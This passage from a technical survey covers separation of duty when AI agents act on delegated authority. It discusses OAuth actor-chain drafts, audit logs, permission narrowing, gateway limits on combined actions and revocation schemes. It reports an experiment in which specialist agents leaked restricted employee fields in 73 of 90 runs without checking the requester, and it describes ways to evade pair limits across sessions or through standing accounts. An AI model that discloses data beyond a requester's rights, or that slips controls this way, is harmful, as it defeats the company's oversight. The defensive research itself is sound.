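*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) is the work most relevant to separation of duty. The draft is dated June 15, 2026 and expires on December 17. Under it, a token could be marked as following one of six profiles. The actors listed in such a token would be authoritative rather than informational, so payment software could apply the rule of separate chains. Tokens without a profile would keep the old restriction.

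The six profiles combine two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure. In the "declared" profiles, the authorization server attests to the chain. In the "verified" profiles, each actor also signs a proof of its own hop. In either kind, a token can show the whole chain, a selection from it, or only the current actor.

For separation of duty, how much the token discloses matters more than the signatures. If the server leaves S out of the token, the payment software cannot detect that S took part in both steps. Prasad and colleagues warn that decisions based on the path need a profile that discloses it. Yet they illustrate the profile that shows only the current actor with a bank's wire-payment pipeline, where a company might well want to know about a shared orchestrator.

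The draft also lets the server replace the user's name with an alias that stays the same only within one workflow. This protects privacy, but if preparing and approving a check counted as two workflows, Alice could appear under two aliases, and even a Type-1 constraint would treat her as two people. A company that uses aliases therefore needs either to have the authorization server compare the users' identities or to let the payment software look up who is behind each alias.

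*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one consistent form of the "act" claim across several kinds of token, so that companies can exchange information about agents and the people they work for. The draft dates from April 2026 and was set to expire on November 1, 2026. A companion proposal by McGuinness explains that the profile is deliberately narrow. Under the profile, the party presenting a token can prove that it has the right key, but the parties at earlier hops cannot.

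Prakash reviewed other drafts from early 2026 and found none that covered the whole problem. One binds an agent's identity to its owner's, which is the link a source-based rule needs, but it handles only two parties, not a longer chain. Another preserves the original user's identity as a request passes between services, but only within one organization's systems. A third, AIMS, is meant to combine existing standards into a general model, but its authorization section still contained the note "TODO Security".

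A company deploying agents now should probably not wait for these drafts. It can enforce Type-1 and simple Type-2 constraints with the existing standard, and keep its own records of the intermediate links in each chain.

### When an agent uses its own authority

All these methods assume that the performer uses delegated authority, but often it uses its own. Suppose the company has a payments agent, P, with a standing account that can approve checks. Acting for Alice, A1 prepares a check and then asks P to approve it. P does so under its own account. The payment software records Alice as the source of the first step and P as the source of the second, so it finds no conflict, although Alice's agent brought about both.

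This is a form of the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988. A program with more authority than its requester uses that authority on the requester's behalf, and the service that carries out the action receives only the program's identity. Delegation rules don't apply because A1 passed P a request but no authority. The GitHub loophole in which an Actions workflow approved its author's change worked in much the same way.

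P can fix this by acting on the requester's authority instead of its own. If A1 sends its token with the request, P can exchange it for one with Alice as subject and P as current actor. The payment software then identifies Alice as the source of both steps and refuses the approval. This works only if P's standing account cannot approve checks by itself. Otherwise, P could ignore the token and proceed as before. If P has to keep that permission, the software in front of P should at least record whose request P was answering.

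### An experiment on privileged agents

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether capable agents ask who is behind a request. It is a set of simulated workplaces for studying failures between agents, and one of the workplaces concerns delegated authorization.

An employee with few access rights asks an assistant agent an ordinary planning question, such as one about a project's budget, and never requests anything confidential. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it asks a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist can read the full record, including four fields that the employee is not allowed to see. It replies to the assistant, which answers the employee.

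Ma and colleagues deliberately made this arrangement vulnerable. The request did not include the employee's identity, and the software did not restrict which fields the specialist could read. The specialist was instructed to trust the assistant and give complete answers. But it also had a channel for questioning the assistant's side, and any question sent there returned the employee's verified identity and the fields the employee was allowed to see.

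Ten models each did the task nine times, three times in each department, for a total of 90 runs:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The specialist disclosed restricted information to the assistant | 73 of 90 |
| Restricted information reached the employee | 70 of 90 |
| The specialist used the channel at all | 6 of 90 |
| The specialist asked who the employee was or what the employee could see | 0 of 90 |

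In six runs, specialists used the channel to ask about business matters, such as which fiscal year applied, but only after they had read the record. The replies also included the employee's access rights, but no specialist acted on them. The assistants added little protection, since they passed on 70 of the 73 disclosures.

The specialists revealed no one's pay in the 30 human resources runs, but 21 of their answers included performance ratings. They seem to have judged which facts were sensitive in general rather than checking what this employee was entitled to know. The number of runs with a disclosure varied widely by model, from one in nine to all nine.

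The figure of 70 comes from an AI judge that had to quote the passage containing the disclosure. A search for unique markers hidden in the restricted fields found only 32 cases, because agents often paraphrased. A company that checks its agents' output by searching for exact strings would miss many leaks for the same reason.

Ma and colleagues then changed the handoff. Every request to the specialist now had to include the employee's identity, the record it concerned, the fields the employee could see, and the question. Ordinary software checked these details against the login session and the access policy, and rejected incomplete requests before they reached the specialist. In 20 new runs, no restricted information reached the employee, and all 20 answers passed a basic check for relevance.

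This supports carrying the source in software, but the evidence is limited. With 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 16%. All 20 used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the ten models in the main experiment, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The relevance check required only one keyword from the task. In one run, the software rejected all three requests to the specialist, and the assistant answered from the public directory. Some of the improvement may therefore come from specialists answering less often.

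The 78% figure is also not an estimate of how often this happens in real companies, since the setup removed most of the usual protections. The experiment also concerned reading records, not approving payments. In 90 runs, no specialist asked about the requester, even though they could have used a channel to get an answer. This is the finding that transfers best to other settings, so a company should not count on P to ask whose agent A1 is.

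### What the audit record must hold

Companies need records even if their software enforces the rule, because some violations become visible only when somebody compares several steps. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, would require an entry for each hop that records the delegator, the delegatee, the time, the permissions and the party that issued or validated the delegation. An entry can also include the purpose and its own identifier. A service would check that the delegatee of each hop is the delegator of the next, so that the chain has no gaps.

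These entries describe a chain but not the work done with it. For separation of duty, the record of each step should contain:

- the workflow, the instance and the step, such as "issue check, 1042, approve"
- the time, and whether the software allowed or refused the request
- the performer and the source
- every hop between them, with the details above
- the role or permission that the performer used
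- for a standing account, the person responsible for it and whoever made the request

The instance number is easy to overlook. Prasad and colleagues' draft gives each workflow an identifier that stays the same along its chain, but the preparation and approval of one check may begin as separate requests with separate identifiers, connected only by the check number.

Jones and colleagues note that identifying an actor may require both its name and the server that issued the name. If two departments run their own servers, "A1" may refer to two different agents, and one agent may have two names. The record should store both parts, and the company should keep a list of which names belong to the same agent or person. It has to keep old entries, because a sub-agent may exist for only a few minutes and an audit may take place a year later.

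The software that makes the decision, not the agent, should write the record. Suresh and Gao point out that a log written separately from the decision can omit or misstate it. AgentCap makes the decision and creates the record in the same branch of its code, then puts the record's identifier into the token before signing it, so that each token can be traced to its decision. It also records refusals and their reasons, which is useful because an agent that tries several ways of approving its own check may be refused a few times before it succeeds.

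A stated purpose is weaker evidence than the other fields because the delegating agent writes it and AIP checks only that it isn't empty. AIP requires one for every hop. It may help an auditor understand an honest mistake, but it will not reveal deliberate deception.

### A sample log

The following invented log covers four checks at the example company. The software records every step but does not enforce the rule, so that the gaps are visible.

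| Time | Check | Step | Performer | Chain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | 1041 | prepare | A1 | Alice → A1 | Alice |
| 09:20 | 1041 | approve | Carol | Carol | Carol |
| 09:31 | 1042 | prepare | A3 | Alice → A1 → A3 | Alice |
| 09:32 | 1042 | approve | A2 | Alice → A2 | Alice |
| 10:05 | 1043 | prepare | A4 | Alice → S → A4 | Alice |
| 10:07 | 1043 | approve | A5 | Carol → S → A5 | Carol |
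| 10:40 | 1044 | prepare | A1 | Alice → A1 | Alice |
| 10:41 | 1044 | approve | P | P (standing account) | |

An auditor might first look for checks that the same party prepared and approved. In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, the search would be:

```
SELECT p.check_no
FROM log AS p
JOIN log AS a ON p.check_no = a.check_no
WHERE p.step = 'prepare'
  AND a.step = 'approve'
  AND p.performer = a.performer;
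```

This query returns nothing, because every check has two different performers. If the auditor changes the last line to `p.source = a.source`, the query returns check 1042, which Alice's agents prepared and approved. The payment software could make the same comparison before accepting an approval, while it can still stop the check.

Check 1043 passes both queries because it has two performers and two sources, but S directed both sub-agents. Finding this overlap requires comparing the whole chains, and the check is a violation only if the company has adopted the rule of separate chains.

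Check 1044 also passes because P has no human source. The source field is therefore empty, and SQL never treats an empty field as equal to anything, so the query doesn't flag the check. The auditor has to search separately for steps with no source, then find out from P's records who asked for the approval. If P kept no records of this, nobody can tell from the log that the request came from Alice's agent.

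## Narrowing authority at each hop and limiting combinations

Narrowing gives each delegatee no more authority than its delegator has. This limits how much authority an agent has, whereas a log only shows whose authority it used. The earlier argument for comparing the roots of two chains depends on this limit. When one person delegates to many agents, narrowing alone preserves some separation-of-duty rules but not the two-Treasurer rule, so some designs also limit which actions agents may combine.

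### Intersecting permissions along a chain

The usual method is to give a delegatee only those permissions that its delegator has and that its own role also allows. Let *K*(*p*) be the set of permissions that party *p* may use, and role(*q*) the set that *q*'s role allows. A delegation from *p* to *q* then gives *q* the intersection:

*K*(*q*) = *K*(*p*) ∩ role(*q*)

Suppose Alice delegates to A1, A1 delegates to sub-agent A3, and A3 delegates to another sub-agent, A6:

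| Party | Its own role allows | Authority it ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | read invoices, read supplier records, prepare checks, approve checks | all four |
| A1 | read invoices, read supplier records, prepare checks, send email | read invoices, read supplier records, prepare checks |
| A3 | read invoices, prepare checks, edit supplier records | read invoices, prepare checks |
| A6 | read invoices, approve checks | read invoices |

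The last row shows why the software has to intersect permissions at every hop. Alice may approve checks and A6's role allows it, so software that checked only the two ends of the chain would let A6 approve them. But A1's role does not include that permission, so A1 could not pass it on. In *Proof-of-Continuity*, Gallo (2026) states the general point that a permission dropped at one hop cannot reappear at a later one. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves by induction on the length of the chain that authority can only shrink or stay the same. That paper is about add-on skills that call other skills, but the proof is the same for agents.

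Red Hat's demonstration system grants only the permissions that every party in the chain holds. One user has access to Finance and Admin, so he can open three of the five documents, including a public one. Through an agent limited to Finance and Engineering, he can open only two. An agent with access to every department cannot open Human Resources documents for him, because he has no right to them himself. Companies that copy the design should check its tokens, which put the latest agent in the "sub" claim and the user in the innermost "act" claim. This reverses the order in the token exchange standard, so a Type-1 check that compared "sub" claims would compare agents instead of people.

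*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) treats time the same way as permissions. Every permission has an expiry time, which a delegatee may shorten but not extend. An attacker who takes over A3 can only read invoices and prepare checks, and only until A3's permissions expire.

The intersection is simple to compute once the software can tell whether one permission is narrower than another, but making that comparison can be difficult. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records", although the two phrases share little wording. Systems may also name permissions differently. If the payment software translates "prepare check" into a bank permission that also releases the money, every hop appears to narrow authority, but A3 gains the power to pay. Gallo classes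 this as an error in the company's policy, which narrowing cannot correct. Surapani and colleagues consider it unsettled how to describe a task's scope precisely, and they describe narrowing at each hop as an intuition that a few early sources share, not yet a consensus.

Authority also has to stay narrow when ordinary faults occur. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes a production AI platform whose gateway tied each session to one workspace. When that step failed, with no attacker involved, the gateway silently continued with a wider scope. The engineers fixed the fault by making the gateway refuse the request whenever that step failed.

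### What a tree of agents can do together

Suppose all the authority in a tree of agents comes from Alice. The following result is a derivation from the definitions above and not a published theorem:

1. Each agent *a* received its authority from Alice or from an agent above it in the tree. Narrowing therefore gives *K*(*a*) ⊆ *K*(Alice).
2. If every agent's set lies within *K*(Alice), so does the union of all the sets. Even together, the agents have no permission that Alice lacks.
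3. A static constraint says that nobody may hold *n* or more permissions from some set *Q*. If Alice holds fewer than *n* of them, any subset of her permissions also contains fewer than *n*.
4. The whole tree, including Alice, therefore satisfies the constraint.

The same argument works for roles as well as permissions. The proposal in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) relies on the similar fact that removing authority can never violate a rule against holding certain things together.

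The result applies to all the agents together, which makes it stronger than a guarantee about each one separately. If the company makes Preparer and Approver mutually exclusive and Alice is a Preparer, she can start a hundred sub-agents and none of them can approve a check. This holds even if they exchange files, share credentials or are all controlled by an attacker, because neither Alice nor any of her agents has permission to approve. The company doesn't need to count the agents or follow what they tell each other, which is a good reason to prefer a static rule for agents' work if it has enough staff for one.

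However, this result applies only when the agents' authority is compared with what Alice holds at the same moment. If an administrator moves her from Preparer to Approver while A1 still has her old authority to prepare checks, Alice and A1 together can prepare and approve them. Tallam's *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* would apparently allow this until A1's permission expired, because it checks a delegation against the authority the delegator held when she made it.

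### Three cases that narrowing does not cover

Suppose Alice, a Preparer, and Carol, an Approver, both delegate authority to a shared agent, S. Authority narrows correctly along each chain, yet S holds a combination of preparing and approving authority that neither Alice nor Carol may hold.

*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) handles this by calculating authority separately for each delegation path. Every request must rely on one verified path, so S cannot combine Alice's and Carol's permissions in a single request. S also cannot choose a path merely to escape a restriction. But preparing and approving a check are two requests, and S can make one on each path. A company that objects to this still needs the rule of separate chains.

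An agent may also have its own standing authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for all employee salaries. The user can't access the human resources database, but the agent can because it does administrative work. If the agent uses its own access to answer, this is the confused deputy problem. In the check example, A1 could prepare a check with Alice's authority and approve it with its own standing account. Alice's tree would then contain a permission that did not come from her.

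Gallo proves that some such gap is unavoidable unless the software looks at where a request came from. According to the theorem, no system can have all three of these properties:

- It decides whether to allow an action without considering which request caused it.
- Its agents may hold other authority alongside the authority that came with a request.
- No request can cause an agent to use authority that the requester lacked.

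With the first two properties, the software can determine only that A1 has permission to approve checks, not whether A1 is doing its own work or Alice's, so it must allow both or neither. Gallo gives up the first property because services usually need some authority of their own. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) builds on this result and likewise assumes that an agent may hold several unrelated sources of authority at once.

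But a strict intersection would sometimes block legitimate work. For example, a payment service's customer has no permissions at the service's bank, yet the service must move money for her. Gallo therefore compares a request with what its originator may cause, which can include more than she may do directly. Under that approach, the company would record that Alice may cause a check to be prepared but may not cause it to be approved. Gallo acknowledges that the model doesn't govern when an agent may start a new chain from its own authority, so a manipulated agent could treat Alice's request as its own idea and act outside her chain.

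The two-Treasurer rule fails for a different reason, even if all authority comes from Alice. She can narrow authority perfectly by letting A1 only prepare checks and A2 only approve them. The delegation tree then holds no more authority than she does, but the rule never limited her authority. It requires two different people, and narrowing the agents' permissions still leaves Alice as the only person involved.

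*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) sets two conditions for a sequence of actions *α* = (*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>k</sub>*). Each action must be authorized, and the sequence as a whole must satisfy a global condition *G*(*α*). Separation of duty belongs in *G*, which narrowing does not address because it affects only the authorization of individual actions.

Dividing the work between agents can hide this. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), Microsoft's guidance for cloud customers cites financial services in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. The paper warns that if agents can approve one another, the separation becomes self-approval. Whether Microsoft's example satisfies a two-person rule depends on whom the two agents act for.

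### The Agentic Principal Chain

*Bounded Agents*, which Xabier Muruaga published in August 2026, adds a version of that global condition. Its Agentic Principal Chain (APC) gives each party a scope with four parts, *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*):

- *R* is the set of resources it may use.
- *A* is the set of action types it may perform, such as "read" or "send external message".
- *D* is the set of data classifications it may handle.
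- *X* is a set of prohibited pairs of action types.

At each hop, the software combines the delegator's scope with the scope of the delegatee's role:

*S*<sub>1</sub> ⊓ *S*<sub>2</sub> = (*R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>, *A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>, *D*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>2</sub>, *X*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *X*<sub>2</sub>)

The permissions shrink and the prohibitions accumulate, so no sub-agent can remove a limit that applied to its parent. A gateway outside the agents records the action types used in the session. If {read, send external message} is in *X* and any agent in the session has read a document, the gateway refuses requests to send external messages.

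An agent inherits the limits of every agent above it in the chain, but not limits added on other branches. If A1's role adds a prohibited pair, the pair applies to A1 and its sub-agents, while A2, on another branch, keeps the scope it received from Alice. A company that wants a limit to cover all of Alice's agents should therefore put it in the scope her session starts with.

The gateway also checks the agent's identity, its remaining budget and whether the action fits the task the user declared at the start. Actions with a high impact score need an approval token, which is valid once and only for that exact action. To enforce separation of duty, the company would also have to require that the approver not be the person who started the session.

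Muruaga proves two theorems about this system. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and each party has a damage budget. Under one theorem, Blast Radius Monotonicity, the set of resources that a compromised party could reach never grows from one hop to the next. The theorem assumes that scopes narrow, that the scores are the same for everyone, and that a delegatee inherits the amount of budget its delegator has already used.

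Suppose Alice's session starts with a ceiling of 1, and each hop lowers the ceiling by 30%, the default in the paper. A1 then has a ceiling of 0.7 and A3 has 0.49. The paper scores external email at 0.78 and a shared team document at 0.40, so A1 cannot send external email, but A3 can still use the document. If earlier actions have used 0.1, A3 has 0.39 left and cannot use the document either. The theorem covers one chain at a time. For branches, *The Agent Operating System* adds the rule that the budgets of agents working at the same time must not total more than their parent has left.

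Composition Soundness concerns the prohibited pairs. Suppose that every outcome the company wants to prevent requires at least two particular action types, and that *X* contains at least one such pair for each outcome. Then no sequence of permitted actions can produce any of those outcomes. Agents would have to use both action types in a prohibited pair, and the gateway would refuse the second because the first would already be in the history.

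This theorem has three assumptions:

- The list of pairs is complete.
- The list does not change during the session.
- The gateway decides on requests one after another. If it considered A1's and A2's requests at the same moment, it might check each against a history that did not yet contain the other, and allow both.

Some attacks need three or more steps, no two of which look suspicious together. For example, an agent might read a document, write its contents to a file and send the file to a colleague. To stop these attacks, Muruaga adds prohibited sequences, which the gateway prevents anyone from completing.

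### How well the limits worked

Muruaga evaluated APC on 3,154 test instances, most from three public benchmarks. For the AgentDojo security tests, Muruaga assumed that the attacker already controlled the model. After the agent's first legitimate action, the test software inserted the attacker's action, so the results do not depend on whether a particular model resists manipulation.

| Benchmark and attack | Success without APC | Success with APC |
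|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy attacks | 100% | 30.0% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The pattern fits the theory. Stealing data takes at least two actions, one to read and one to send, and limits on combinations stopped it completely. Much of the direct harm required only a single action within the agent's scope, which such limits cannot prevent. The lower rates for destruction and manipulation came mainly from checking actions against the declared task.

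The results also show that the gateway's protection depends heavily on a complete and accurate list. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent list, the success rate for stealing data rose from 0% to 39.9%. The stealthy attacks that got through used two types of data-export tool that the evaluation had labeled "write" instead of "send". The lists were short, with three to nine pairs for each set of tasks. But Muruaga wrote them for benchmarks with known attacks, so the 0% success rates show that the gateway enforces a good list but don't show whether a company would write one.

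APC also made the agents less useful. Over 949 pairings of a task with an attack, the share of user tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval. With simulated human approvals, it fell by 8.6 points. The loss varied by type of work:

| Tasks | Completed without APC | With APC, no approvals | With APC and simulated approvals |
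|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack messaging | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Banking, the closest of these to issuing checks, lost the most when nobody could approve actions. The gateway was fast enough, making 99% of its decisions in 0.24 milliseconds or less on an otherwise idle computer.

Muruaga also ran Progent, an existing tool that restricts what each agent may do, on some of the same tasks. It stopped the attacks equally well, and task completion differed by less than two points. The benchmarks are therefore better evidence for this kind of control in general than for APC's limits in particular. None of the tests involved a person using several agents to evade a rule.

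### Combination limits as separation of duty

Suppose the company puts the pair {prepare check, approve check} in the starting scope of Alice's session. If A1 prepares check 1042, the gateway refuses A2's request to approve it, because the history belongs to the session rather than to each agent. Within one session, the limit stops Alice from supplying both Treasurers herself.

Alice can remove the limit, however, because APC lifts the prohibition on a pair of action types for any session whose declared task explicitly includes both. This exception makes sense when the threat is malicious text, since a user may really want an agent to read a report and email it. But the person who starts the session declares the task, and here that person is Alice, whom the rule is supposed to constrain. She need only declare that she wants checks prepared and approved. Prohibited sequences have no such exception,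 and their definition seems to allow sequences of two, so the company should write the rule as the sequence (prepare check, approve check) instead.

Alice can also open two sessions. A1 prepares the check in one and A2 approves it in the other, so neither history contains both actions. Muruaga tested this kind of evasion with reading and sending, and it was the only one of 24 attack variants designed to defeat APC that the gateway let through. Muruaga calls this a documented limitation and leaves tracking across sessions to future work, which would need a lasting record of each chain. The threat model assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions. That may be reasonable for an attacker who has slipped instructions into an invoice, but not for Alice, who opens sessions every day.

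Parkinson and colleagues propose closing part of this gap by having an agent's session record all the authority the agent has held, including any it has given up, and having sub-agents inherit that record. This would stop an agent from alternating between two privileges. The agent also could not escape the record by starting a new session, because the service that issues credentials creates one only when an owner starts a task. But Alice is an owner, and the proposal assumes that owners are benign.

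Making the history last longer does not solve the problem, because APC's pairs concern types of action and don't specify which check or which person. The table shows what would happen if the gateway kept its history in different ways. Carol works in her own sessions and prepared check 1041 in an earlier one.

| The history covers | Alice's agents prepare and approve 1042 in two sessions | In one session, Alice's agents prepare 1042 and approve 1041 | Alice's agent prepares 1042 and Carol approves it |
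|---|---|---|---|
| One session | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| One person, across sessions | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| One check, whoever works on it | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| One person's work on one check | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

The company wants the last row. A history for each session misses the evasion and blocks honest work. A history for each person stops Carol from approving any check once she has prepared one, and a history for each check prevents anyone from approving anything. If the gateway keeps a separate history for each person and check, and counts all of Carol's agents' actions as hers, it makes the same decisions as a Type-1 constraint and needs the same information, which is the source of every step and the check number.

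Muruaga compares APC with the older form of dynamic separation of duty that limits which roles a user may activate in a session, and correctly says that form does not cover combinations of actions by different tools. The comparison omits the form Ahn and Sandhu described, which applies to each object separately and, for checks, is closer than APC to what the company needs.

Per-session limits are more useful for combinations that no legitimate session needs. The company could prohibit "change a supplier's bank details" and "prepare check" in the same session. An agent deceived by a forged invoice could then not redirect a payment by doing both, and Alice would lose little by handling the two jobs in separate sessions.

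Limits can also be enforced across sessions by tracking data. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) argues that limits within one session are not enough once agents share files. Its system for coding agents keeps a ledger of what went into each file. If one agent reads a secret and then writes a file, that history carries over to any agent that reads the file, and the system blocks that agent from sending data out. In a test with 12 five-stage attacks and 12 legitimate workflows, the system stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate work. An idealized policy that evaluated each action separately missed four of the attacks.

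Hegelich and colleagues call this "compositional separation of duties", although it separates actions rather than people. If preparing a check left a mark on the check's file, A2 would inherit the mark in any session, and the system could refuse its approval. Carol's agent would also inherit the mark when it opened the file, and the system would refuse its approval too. The ledger would need to record under whose authority each mark was made.

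The limits hold up better if an attacker controls several agents. Muruaga's main threat model has one compromised party, but the theorems do not depend on any agent behaving well, because the gateway computes the scopes and keeps the history. Even if A1 and A2 are both compromised in the same session, they cannot complete a prohibited pair. Muruaga notes that coordination between sessions remains a risk, for example if the same forged invoice deceives both A1 and Carol's agent C1.

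Khan and Syed's design could limit the damage once a monitoring system reports that A1 is compromised. The software can then restrict the agents above and below A1 in that chain, even though their credentials are still valid. It does not restrict unrelated chains, so C1 would keep working normally unless the company's policy linked the two through the check they share.

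## Withdrawing a delegation

Restricting a compromised agent limits the damage, but Alice may also want to take back the authority she delegated to A1, either because it has finished its work or because she no longer trusts it. If A1 has delegated to sub-agents, she must also decide what happens to them, and the wrong choice can hide whose authority was used to prepare a check.

### Eight ways to revoke

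Hagström, Jajodia, Parisi-Presicce and Wijesekera classified revocation schemes in 2001, drawing on those that database systems already used. Their classification has three dimensions, each with two options:

- Propagation: a local revocation affects only the party that loses the loan. A global one also affects those to whom that party passed the authority on.
- Dominance: under a weak revocation, the party keeps any loans of the same authority from others. Under a strong one, it also loses loans from lenders whose own authority depends on the revoker.
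- Resilience: a delete removes the loan. A negative leaves it in the records and adds a negative authorization that blocks it.

Together these options yield eight schemes. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, define them step by step. If *i* has lent authority to *j*, a weak local delete works as follows:

1. Delete the loan from *i* to *j*.
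2. If *j* has thereby lost the right to lend, delete every loan that *j* made.
3. Replace each of those loans with an identical one from *i*.

A weak global delete omits the replacements and repeats the second step for everyone further down the chain who loses the right to delegate. The strong versions also delete delegations from any delegator that is not independent of *i*. A delegator is independent of *i* if some chain from the resource's owner reaches it without passing through *i*.

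The right scheme depends on the reason for revoking. Cramer and colleagues would keep an employee's past delegations if she is only changing jobs and delete them if she has abused her rights. Most sub-agents exist only to do their parent's work, so a global revocation is usually the better default for agents. A local revocation makes sense when Alice replaces A1 with a newer version and wants A1's sub-agents to keep working.

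Negative authorizations suit temporary suspensions, because lifting the block restores the earlier state. The restrictions that Khan and Syed place on compromised agents also leave the original delegation in place.

Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, found several faults in the original definitions, including one that concerns timing. Suppose Alice has delegated the same authority separately to A1 and A2, and she revokes her delegation to A1 with a strong global delete. A2 normally keeps its authority. But if A1 also delegated the authority to A2 just before the revocation, A2 loses even the authority it received directly from Alice. This fault matters more with agents, which can delegate many times in the seconds it takes a person to revoke.

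### A sub-agent with authority from Alice and Carol

Suppose the security office has made Alice and Carol Preparers, and the following loans of that role exist:

- Alice has lent it to A1 and A2, and both may lend it further.
- A2 has lent it to A1 for use only, without the right to lend it on.
- A1 has lent it to sub-agents A3 and A6 for use only.
- Carol has also lent it to A3 for use only.

Alice now revokes her loan to A1. The four kinds of delete leave different loans in place:

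| Scheme | A1's authority comes from | A3's authority comes from | A6's authority comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak local | A2 | Alice and Carol | Alice |
| Weak global | A2 | Carol | Nobody |
| Strong local | Nobody | Alice and Carol | Alice |
| Strong global | Nobody | Carol | Nobody |

The corresponding negatives leave the same agents able to prepare checks but keep the blocked loans on file.

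Carol's loan to A3 remains in every row because her authority does not depend on Alice. Under the weak schemes, A1 can still prepare checks because Alice's other agent, A2, has lent it the role, a result Alice may not expect. To stop A1, she needs a strong revocation. A strong global revocation removes all of her authority from A1 and its sub-agents without interrupting A3's work for Carol.

### Who may revoke, and when

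Zhang and colleagues adapted the classification for RDM2000 by dropping negative authorizations and adding a dimension called grant-dependency. Only the delegator may make a grant-dependent revocation. Any original member of the delegator's role may make a grant-independent one, although the paper's formal rule is narrower and allows only parties earlier in the delegation path. RDM2000 also has eight types of revocation, but "strong" has a different meaning. A strong revocation also removes the delegatee from roles senior to the revoked one, since those roles would still include it.

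By default, whoever can delegate a role can also revoke it. Companies should probably let other Treasurers revoke as well, so that Carol can stop A1 when Alice is ill.

In RDM2000, a non-cascading revocation (the equivalent of a local one) leaves a gap in the delegation tree. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the revoker take over the delegations made by the party she removed. This is safe if the revoker is Alice, because the sub-agents' authority still starts with her. But if Carol revokes A1's role and takes over its delegation to A3, the records will list Carol as the source of A3's authority. Alice could then approve a check that A3 is preparing on her instructions. Anyone other than the original delegator should therefore have to use cascading revocation, which also revokes any roles the delegatee passed on.

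Software can carry out a cascading revocation eagerly, by removing every affected delegation immediately, or lazily, by checking the whole delegation path when a delegatee next activates the role. The eager method is hard to implement across many systems. The lazy method is easier, and Zhang and colleagues argue that it creates no dangerous delay because nobody can activate a revoked role. However, an agent may activate a role once and then work for hours, so for agents the software should check the path at every step.

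When Alice sets a time limit in RDM2000, she also chooses the type of revocation that happens when it expires. Like Barka and Sandhu, Zhang and colleagues consider time limits insufficient by themselves, and add that people can easily set them too long or too short.

RDM2000 does not let A3 hold the role through delegations from both Alice and Carol, so a cascading revocation by Alice would leave A3 without the role, and Carol would have to make a new delegation to restore it.

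The workflow model *DW-RBAC* is more flexible. Negrello (2007), whose thesis *Um Modelo Discricionário de Delegação e Revogação* builds on the model, writes that a user can delegate a task to someone outside the role it normally requires. An organization can also write rules for a single case, including rules that require certain tasks to be done by different people or by the same person. A company could therefore bar A1 from check 1042 and let it continue with other checks.

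Negrello also describes an older database model, by Griffiths and Wade, that uses the times of delegations to decide which ones survive. A delegation can support only those made after it. Suppose A3 may lend the role too, and the following happens:

- At 9:00, A3 receives the role from A1, on Alice's authority.
- At 9:05, A3 lends it to A7.
- At 9:10, Carol lends the role to A3.
- At 9:15, Alice revokes.

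Under the older rule, A7 loses the role because Carol's delegation came too late to support it. Negrello argues that most applications should consider the rights that exist now, so Negrello and Wainer let each party keep whatever rights its remaining chains support. That causes less disruption, but the older rule has an advantage for separation of duty. A7 started work on Alice's authority, and letting it continue on Carol's changes the source of its authority in the middle of a task.

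A delegation should also end if the delegator loses the authority she delegated, as *Delegation Management Modeling in a Security Policy based Environment* (2013) requires. Otherwise, after Alice moves from Preparer to Approver, her agent could still prepare work for her to approve.

### Revoking one loan among several

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define precisely which agents should lose authority when somebody withdraws one delegation. They treat the delegations as a graph *G*, in which each delegation is an edge. Let reach(*G*) be the set of agents that at least one chain connects to a trusted starting point. Revoking edge *e* should then affect exactly these agents:

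*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

These are the agents for which every chain of authority used *e*. In the example, if A2 had made no loan to A1, revoking Alice's loan to A1 would remove authority from A1 and A6, but A3 would keep its authority through Carol.

Simpler methods can revoke too much or too little. Revoking everything below A1 also stops A3, which interrupts Carol's work. If another company runs A6, a system that revokes only within one organization leaves A6 authorized, which is a security failure.

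Liu and colleagues tested how often this happens using LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation:

| Method | Withdrawals with exactly the right result | Shared agents correctly kept |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | 320 of 320 |
| Revoke everything below | 35.7% | 0 of 320 |
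| Revoke within one organization | 49.0% | Not reported |

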